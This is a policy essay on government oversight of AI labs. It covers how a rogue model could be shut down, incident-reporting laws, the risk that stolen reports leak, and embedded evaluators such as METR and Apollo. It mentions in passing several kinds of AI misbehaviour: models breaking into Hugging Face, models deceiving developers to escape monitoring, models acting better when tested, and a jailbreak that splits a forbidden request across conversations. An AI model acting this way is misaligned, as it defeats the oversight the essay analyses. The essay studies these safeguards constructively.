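If nobody can stop the software, the government might try to cut power to the data center. Colgan and colleagues treat this as the last of six steps, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, a shutdown of the model by its developer, a shutdown of the building by its operator, and forced disconnection from the internet. Each of these earlier steps can fail. For example, the developer may not control every copy of the model, and the authorities would have to reach many private companies to block every network connection.

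They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law. The authorities would first have to find the right building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so many smaller sites could do it. Data centers also have their own backup power, which kept them running on two recent occasions when they lost their grid connection. If the companies would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

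The paper considers a moderately dangerous system in a known location, not one that can copy itself faster than officials can respond. In an obvious national emergency, officials might also ignore the legal obstacles. Within those limits, the paper usefully criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. That criticism applies to H.R. 9917 when the developer has lost control of the system, because an order to the developer would then accomplish little.

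### Britain's refusal

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords urged the British government to take emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC).

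Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a single country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from the companies and the operators of their infrastructure, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). The objection is weaker in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The June order stopped Anthropic's models in every country. But the objection would apply fully to a Chinese model or to any copy running abroad.

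This American reach worries other governments. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). O'Grady argues that the bill would discourage foreign governments from using American AI agents. It might, but those governments already know from the June order that Washington can cut them off. A published law with a right of appeal should alarm them less than an unpublished letter.

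The British government has since sought other powers. On October 19 it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A foreign lab could refuse to admit the inspectors, but it might then have trouble doing business in Britain.

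## Incident reports that AI labs must send to governments

A government cannot decide how to respond to a dangerous AI system until it learns that something has gone wrong, and the developer usually knows first. California already requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The European Union has similar rules, and a bill in Congress would add a federal duty. Each of these creates a reporting channel, which is a required way for a lab to send an authority information about incidents or risks.

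### How a report differs from a connection

A lab's own staff write a report and send it to a government server. The server holds no password or key to the lab's computers, so an intruder who took it over could read what labs had sent but could not stop a model, watch its users or copy its weights. By contrast, a connection such as a carrier's wiretap portal or a remote off switch in a chip lets whoever controls it, including an intruder, keep getting data or issuing commands.

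An intruder could still use a reporting office to attack a lab indirectly. Someone who controlled an official's email account could ask for more detail about a recent incident, and the lab would probably be expecting such a request. New York and Illinois require large developers to name three contact people. Both states will leave the contact details out of the list of registered developers they publish, but an intruder who obtained them could use them to choose whom to deceive. A lab can protect itself by calling the office back on a number it already has.

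### The three state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

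The report, which could fit on one page, has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Few incidents will qualify for reporting under SB 53. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if it does so in a way that materially increases such a risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, unless the models had deceived OpenAI to get out.

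Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Since incidents should be rare, these summaries will probably make up most of what California collects. A foreign intelligence service might also find them more useful than incident reports, because they can describe unreleased models.

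Both kinds of report go through an online portal. Cal OES links to it on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page and invites members of the public to use it too, so the portal has to accept connections from anywhere.

SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, which keeps journalists and rival companies from obtaining them through records requests but doesn't protect them from hackers. The law also requires the office to protect reports about internal use from unauthorized access and to show them only to staff with a specific need to know, but it doesn't require this for other incident reports. The office and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

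The same exemption covers reports from employees who warn the state about their own lab. A spy who obtained those reports would learn which employees were unhappy with the lab and might try to recruit them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident and its four required items, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share the reports with other government bodies at its discretion. The office "may consider" the security risks of sharing them, while California's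 officials are required to consider those risks.

New York's law may not shield the quarterly summaries from public records requests. It exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, along with assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one," but the duty to send those assessments is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting mistake, which the legislature could easily fix by correcting the number. The state's general exemption for trade secrets might cover much of the material anyway.

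Illinois followed on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's duties begin only in 2028, but the incident-reporting section has no such delay. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer has 72 hours to send the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general a report with the date, the reasons and a short statement. Illinois exempts these reports, along with any unredacted audits and auditors' notes the state receives, from its freedom of information law.

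### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to the largest models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to comply. Companies can sign the code or show that they comply by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

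European reports contain much more than American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says they include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

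Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics, the company's assessment of systemic risks and its measures against them. The AI Office will therefore have a description of every signatory's safeguards, even if no incident occurs.

Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. On paper this is better than the American state laws, which have no deletion rule for these reports. But the article sets no deadline for deletion, and officials can nearly always find a reason why an old report might still be useful.

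### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The report would include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the under secretary required by regulation.

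The bill defines incidents more broadly than the states do. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Stolen weights would count, and so would any loss of control. The loss-of-control trigger would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

The under secretary would have to limit access to all incident reports, not only those about internal use, to staff with a specific need to know. But state attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports. The bill provides for regulations on sending them copies securely, but these would not protect the copies once they are in a state's files.

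Another clause of the FRONTIER Act could expose more than the incident reports. Developers must publish their safety frameworks but may black out passages to protect their cybersecurity or public safety. Under the three state laws, developers keep the unredacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also make them send it to the under secretary, so the Commerce Department would collect the passages that labs considered too dangerous to publish. The need-to-know rule does not mention these copies, though the bill does call for rules on processing sensitive information securely.

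The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed by Representative Moran, would require developers to report incidents to the secretary of commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran co-sponsored, also includes a duty to report to the Department of Homeland Security.

Every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. From January 2027 a lab might have to report the same grave incident to five offices, two in Illinois and one each in California, New York and Brussels. If each office had an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 percent. With 20 more offices it would be about 40 percent. The 2 percent is an assumption, but at any other rate the chance would still rise with the number of offices.

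### What a stolen report would tell an attacker

Suppose a user gets past a model's safeguards by spreading a forbidden request over several conversations, and the resulting agent carries out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The lab discovers the cause on day 0 and repairs the safeguard on day 10. In New York it must report by day 3, so anyone who steals the report that day has a week to exploit the weakness. In California it can wait until day 15, five days after the repair. The shorter deadline gets help to victims sooner, but more reports will describe problems the lab has not yet fixed.

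How much the thief can do in that week depends on how detailed the report is. A short statement would reveal that the safeguard can fail, in which model, and roughly how. That would save the thief some searching, but they would still have to work out the method. A root cause analysis that included the user's actual requests would let them copy the attack within minutes.

Once the lab has repaired the safeguard, the report loses most of its value to an attacker, but not all. A narrow repair may block the exact requests in the report but miss slight variations. Other labs' models may have the same weakness, and a customer who runs a private copy of the model may not have installed the fix. The report could also show how the lab detected the attack, which would help the next attacker avoid detection.

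The risk also depends on how long the intruder stays. If an office received one such report a month, each describing a weakness that the lab would take another seven days to fix, an intruder who copied all the office's files once would find a usable weakness less than a quarter of the time. An intruder who stayed for a year, as Salt Typhoon did in some networks, could read all 12 reports as they arrived. Deleting old reports would do little against that intruder, so it would help much more to leave out the technical details until the lab had fixed the problem.

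### The chemical plants' security plans

The closest precedent is a break-in at CISA, the agency that would administer the AI Kill Switch Act. Starting in 2007, an anti-terrorism program required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to report them through a website called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). Plants that the program covered also had to submit an assessment of their security weaknesses and a plan for protecting the site. They sent in personal details of employees and visitors who would enter restricted areas, so that these people could be checked for links to terrorism. Congress let the program expire in July 2023, but CISA still had the records six months later.

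The intruder came in through an Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets people reach a private network over the internet. On January 19, 2024, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against newly discovered flaws in Ivanti's devices. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, later wrote that the agency rapidly followed its own order, but the break-in began on January 23. The intruder installed a webshell, a small program that runs commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA took the system offline on January 26, after a security researcher and a supplier warned the agency.

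CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder might have seen their chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, personnel submissions and account details. CISA had found no evidence that anyone had copied data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The data was encrypted, and CISA wrote that the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys.

In April, the Department of Homeland Security had sent Congress a less reassuring notice, which Grassley (2025), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published with a letter demanding more information. According to the notice, CSAT was "antiquated" and gave investigators only limited visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence." Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys inside the CSAT environment, although CISA believed the intruder could not have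 seen them. The letter to the plants mentioned neither the copies nor the limited visibility. Quite possibly nobody took anything, but the plants had less reason to be confident of that than their letter suggested.

CISA sent that letter on June 20, 146 days after it took the system offline. News of the break-in came out in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, and CISA then confirmed that it had shut down two systems. Congress received its first formal notice on March 29. CISA also briefed industry groups, though Easterly did not say when. A plant that relied on the June letter would not have known for nearly five months that hackers might have its security plan.

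The people in the personnel files were harder to reach because CISA had never had authority to collect their addresses. The system held details of 506,191 people, including each person's full name and date of birth. CISA asked the plants to notify them voluntarily and without payment. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking for the results of the forensic investigation.

The flaw was in Ivanti's device, but the law created the collection of assessments behind it. Without the program, many plants would not have written such detailed assessments, and none would have stored them with other plants' assessments. An AI lab, by contrast, has to work out why its safeguards failed in order to fix them, so a reporting law mostly adds a second copy of that analysis, in a place the lab cannot protect.

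AI incident reports also go out of date faster. A lab can often repair a safeguard within days, but a plant may need years to move a storage tank, so an old plant assessment can still help an attacker. The quarterly summaries and the EU's model reports go out of date more slowly than incident reports, because a lab may use the same monitoring methods for several generations of models.

### The federal courts' sealed filings

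The federal courts had a similar problem. In August 2025, Politico reported that hackers had broken into the courts' electronic filing system and might have exposed the identities of confidential informants. The New York Times then reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Prosecutors have to file sealed documents with the courts, so they could not have avoided the risk by withholding them. In January 2021, after an earlier breach, the courts had begun taking their most sensitive documents on paper or on a portable drive and storing them on computers with no network connection. After the 2025 breach, some courts extended such restrictions to more sealed filings. This made the documents slower to file and read, but kept them out of reach of anyone who broke into the filing system.

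### What governments lose without reports

Requiring no reports would be the surest way to prevent such leaks, but governments would then learn only what labs chose to tell them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly, and Anthropic has described similar incidents, but a company that expected a lawsuit or a drop in its share price might not disclose an incident. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, argues that testing models before release is not enough and that developers should also report harmful events, so that the government and the public can learn about the technology as it changes.

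An office that receives reports from several labs may also see patterns that no single lab can. If two labs report that the same trick defeated their safeguards, the office can warn a third before anyone tries it there. Early reporting can save evidence too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants companies to document warning signs continuously, because such information is easily lost or overwritten. Vodafone's missing access logs are an example of how quickly evidence can be lost.

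These benefits depend on officials acting on what they receive. CISA's 2022 report on weaknesses in the phone networks stayed unpublished for four years. The AI laws at least require regular public summaries that omit companies' names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Incident reports also depend on labs knowing what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the government still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. A lab that is unsure may report too little, or may protect itself by reporting everything, which would give anyone who stole the reports more to read.

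On balance, the reports are worth having. The short American ones would give a thief little technical information, and a government that learns of a loss of control months late has missed the chance to limit the damage. There is much less reason to collect detailed descriptions of safeguards and weaknesses in one place.

### Giving a thief less to steal

The simplest protection is for governments to ask labs for less information. An office can learn from the states' four items that something serious has happened and whom to call. The danger is that governments will ask for more, since New York's office can require more information after an incident and the federal under secretary could add to the list by regulation. Either could adopt a rule that a first report must not contain enough detail for a reader to repeat an attack.

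Officials will sometimes need that detail, for example to judge whether a repair works. They could have the lab send it in a technical annex after the repair, with a final deadline so that the lab could not postpone it indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed. The EU's schedule of updates and a final report would suit this arrangement. Waiting for the repair would work badly when other labs have the same weakness, because they need the details before the first lab finishes. In that case the office could ask the labs' security teams to talk to each other directly, without keeping a copy of the details itself.

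Officials could also read the annex at the lab. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already let developers require auditors to review documents on site without copying or removing anything. Under the same rule for officials, the agency would have no technical file to steal. But travel takes time, and a lab that keeps the only copy could quietly change it. To guard against that, the lab could include a cryptographic hash of the annex in its first report. A hash is a code computed from the text, and changing even one letter would produce a different code. Officials could recalculate the hash when they visited and compare it with the one in the report, but a thief could not use it to reconstruct the text.

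Reports that must leave the lab need better encryption than CSAT had. The lab could encrypt each one with the office's public key before sending it, and the office could keep the matching private key on a computer with no network connection. An intruder on the reporting server would then find only unreadable files. Staff would have to carry each report to the offline computer, which is a reasonable burden for an office that expects a few dozen a year.

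Deleting old technical details would limit what a single theft could expose. CSAT held up to 16 years of submissions, including many from plants that had presumably changed their defenses since. An AI office could delete the technical details a year after the repair and keep the date, the type of incident and the outcome, which would be enough to count incidents and notice trends. It could no longer reexamine an old case in depth, unless the lab had to keep its own copy for longer.

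Sending incident reports to a single recipient would reduce the number of copies. California's law already allows this, because the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state rule. New York's law allows it only in part, because developers would still have to send the state a copy of every federal report.

Governments could also set themselves a deadline for telling labs that someone may have stolen their incident reports. New York gives a lab 72 hours to report an incident, but its law sets no time limit for this warning. A lab that learned of a theft within three days could speed up an unfinished repair, watch for the attack described in the report and warn its customers, whereas the chemical plants could not respond until June.

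## Outside monitors and evaluators with access inside AI labs

An incident report contains only what a lab's own staff noticed and chose to include. Outsiders who want to know more have to examine the lab's models, records and working habits themselves. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this for some embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside an AI company. Labs grant most of this access voluntarily, and private organizations conduct most of the assessments. An intruder could use the access to steal anything from a password the lab can cancel to a complete model it can never get back.

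### What each kind of access exposes

The least risky arrangement lets an outsider query a model that stays on the lab's servers. The outsider gets an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to the model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes among its testers, along with the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Someone who stole a tester's key could use an unreleased model until the lab noticed and canceled the key. The thief could not copy the weights but could collect many answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them.

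Testing models without their safeguards creates a greater security risk. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so evaluators sometimes ask for a version that doesn't, to learn what a criminal could do after getting past the refusals. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and reviews labs' safety claims, holds access keys to such models. It also holds keys that reveal a model's hidden chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers. A thief who stole these keys could get help with cyberattacks from a model that doesn't refuse, and a rival company could use the hidden reasoning to train its own models.

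Some evaluators also read internal documents and logs. METR puts model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of company data. An intruder who read this material could learn how a lab builds its models and where its safeguards have failed. The theft of training secrets would mainly hurt the lab, while a criminal who stole a key to an unguarded model could use it to hurt other people.

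A continuous data feed would automatically send an outsider information such as how many chips a lab is using or what its AI agents are doing. Of the types of access on this scale, it would most resemble a wiretap system, because an intruder at the receiving end would keep getting new data until somebody noticed. None of the agreements that labs announced in 2026 appears to include such a feed. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service comes closest, but it reports on the condition and use of chips, not on what they compute.

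Letting an outside party hold the model weights creates the most exposure. If the weights were stolen, canceling an account would not help the lab, because the thief could run the model on other machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The theft might also be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. No developer of a closed frontier model has said publicly that it gave an evaluator its weights to keep, but a bill in the Senate would let the government demand them.

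### Anthropic's six resident evaluators

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access." The team's six members use internal tools on equipment and in a workspace that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions.

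Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the arrangement. It cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but an evaluator can read that information and tell the public what follows from it. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator and can rely on the law if a bank shuts them out, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

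Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards yet exist for what an embedded evaluator should see or how it should report, so each lab negotiates its own terms.

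### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. It is not taking payment for the work. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They work at OpenAI on devices it supplies. OpenAI approves each person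 in advance and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results and the rest of the unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This keeps details of the newest models away from rivals and thieves, but the public will learn nothing from the pilot about these models, which it knows the least about.

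Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for attempts by models to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. They want to know whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal them.

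In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

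The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The Slack restriction does have a security benefit. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about its technology, the New York Times reported the following year. But OpenAI's employees already have Slack accounts, so a few more would add little risk. The restriction on conversations mainly protects OpenAI from what its employees might reveal. It is harder to defend on security grounds because a conversation gives a hacker no account to steal.

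### Auditors and government testers

The White House accord of September 2026 may bring auditors into more companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

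The promise to hire an auditor could cover someone who only reads policies and interviews managers, or someone who tests unreleased models from a desk inside the lab. The added exposure therefore depends on the contracts the six companies sign.

Governments also test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have mostly done so by agreement with the developers. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes versions of its models ranging from fully guarded to completely unprotected. A break-in at either institute could therefore expose more than ordinary questions and answers. The FBI's recent record is a reason not to assume that a government office is safer than a lab.

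A few laws make access compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. Britain's proposed inspection powers would also be compulsory.

### What outsiders learned from access

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that access is useful. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) examined that argument using unpublished material and concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no."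 METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests of the model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered models as they stood on July 15. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because research that accelerates too much could move faster than people can make it safe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data, so it could test claims that ordinary readers could not.

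The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but it makes METR's independence very important.

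Access during development may also reveal dangers that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The danger also depends on company practices, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, though nobody knows whether an evaluator at OpenAI would have noticed the problem in time.

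### A smaller organization's security

Each evaluator needs an account and usually a computer, and both add to the lab's attack surface. Six evaluators would add only 0.2 percent to the number of accounts at a lab where 3,000 employees had comparable access. But an evaluator may read material from several departments, while many employees see only their own projects. Labs also announce which organizations they have let in, so a spy knows whom to target.

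Evaluators also bring security risks from their own organizations. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda," and only those working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and METR monitors its logs for signs of a break-in.

A month later, a thief got around all this through a computer that METR did not manage. METR (2026) explained in August that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. An AI model had written much of the application's code, and a flaw in the code silently turned off the login check. The thief found the server, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, asked an agent for its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

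METR was slow to notice the theft because it often runs very large tests, and the developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. The thief could have done far more harm with a key to a model without safeguards.

In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems, used AI agents to look for flaws and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but someone had put outputs from restricted models in it by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same connection in passing, but METR found no sign that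 they had discovered the flaw or taken any unpublished data.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and tightened its rules on personal servers. It deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering account. It also told the affected AI company about the March theft while still responding to it, far sooner than CISA wrote to the chemical plants. A larger evaluator would have more security staff but could still be breached, as Accenture was by a ransomware gang in 2021.

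The other difficulty is that several labs have let in the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. This lets METR compare the labs, which none of them could do alone. But one break-in at METR could expose all four labs, just as one at an outside firm that runs wiretaps for many carriers could expose every client. Working on each lab's own premises and equipment reduces this risk, because the evaluator has less need to keep copies elsewhere.

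### The exposure labs already have

Evaluators are a small addition to the people and companies that labs already trust. Anthropic runs its models largely in Amazon and Google data centers, and OpenAI relies on Microsoft and other providers. Those companies control the machines that store the weights, so they are closer to having custody of the weights than METR or Transluce is. Labs also hire contractors to write and grade training examples, and buy ordinary business software from dozens of suppliers.

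Employees can do more damage than most outsiders. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. An evaluator could do the same, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to place or recruit someone at a small nonprofit than at a lab. OpenAI's right to approve each assessor helps guard against this, but it also lets the company choose who examines it.

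A spy who wanted model weights would therefore usually do better to target a lab's engineers or cloud provider than its evaluators. But evaluators look for the places where safeguards fail and record them together, so a few pages of notes from METR or Transluce might save an attacker months of searching.

In the voluntary arrangements, the lab has no legal duty to give evaluators access, and it decides who gets an account. The evaluators mostly look at material the lab would hold anyway, which limits what an intruder can gain. But the lab can end the arrangement when the findings become embarrassing.

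### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed to take that choice away from the labs. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will expire with the current session of Congress unless it passes first.

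The bill would require developers to take part and to give the energy secretary, on request, the materials "necessary to carry out the program." These may include a model's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its training and architecture. The department could therefore demand a complete copy of a frontier model, but developers would not have to send one unless asked.

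A developer could object that the department does not need a copy, since officials can test a model on the lab's own servers. But it would be in a weak position to argue, because violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day and nobody could release a covered model without complying. The ban on release would probably matter more than the fine to a lab with a new model ready to sell.

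The bill has no rules on how the department must store the materials, who may see them, when it must delete them, or whether it must tell a developer about a theft. Its opening statement calls for a "secure" program, and the bill provides for classified testing, but it does not classify what developers hand over. General laws would fill some of the gap. It is a crime for federal officials to improperly disclose trade secrets, but that law does not stop hackers. FISMA would also apply, as it did to the FBI's surveillance system.

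The Department of Energy is probably better able than most agencies to guard such a file, because it already protects nuclear weapons designs. It could keep the weights on a classified network with no connection to the internet, though the bill does not require this. But in July 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into ordinary systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the weapons. The department said the attack affected only a very small number of systems.

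Supporters want the program because it would not depend on a lab's goodwill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, welcomed the bill as a way for the government to keep up with a fast-changing technology and found only small issues in it. There is also a reasonable argument that the department should have its own copy of a model so that officials could run classified tests, for example on nuclear weapons, without showing the lab their questions. But that would justify custody for a few tests, not a general power to request weights, and the lack of rules on storage is more than a small issue.

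The mandate itself would create the weakness here, unlike in the documented break-ins at the phone carriers. A lab has to store its weights to run the model, but a second copy at the department would exist only because of the law, and the lab couldn't inspect that copy's defenses or recall it.

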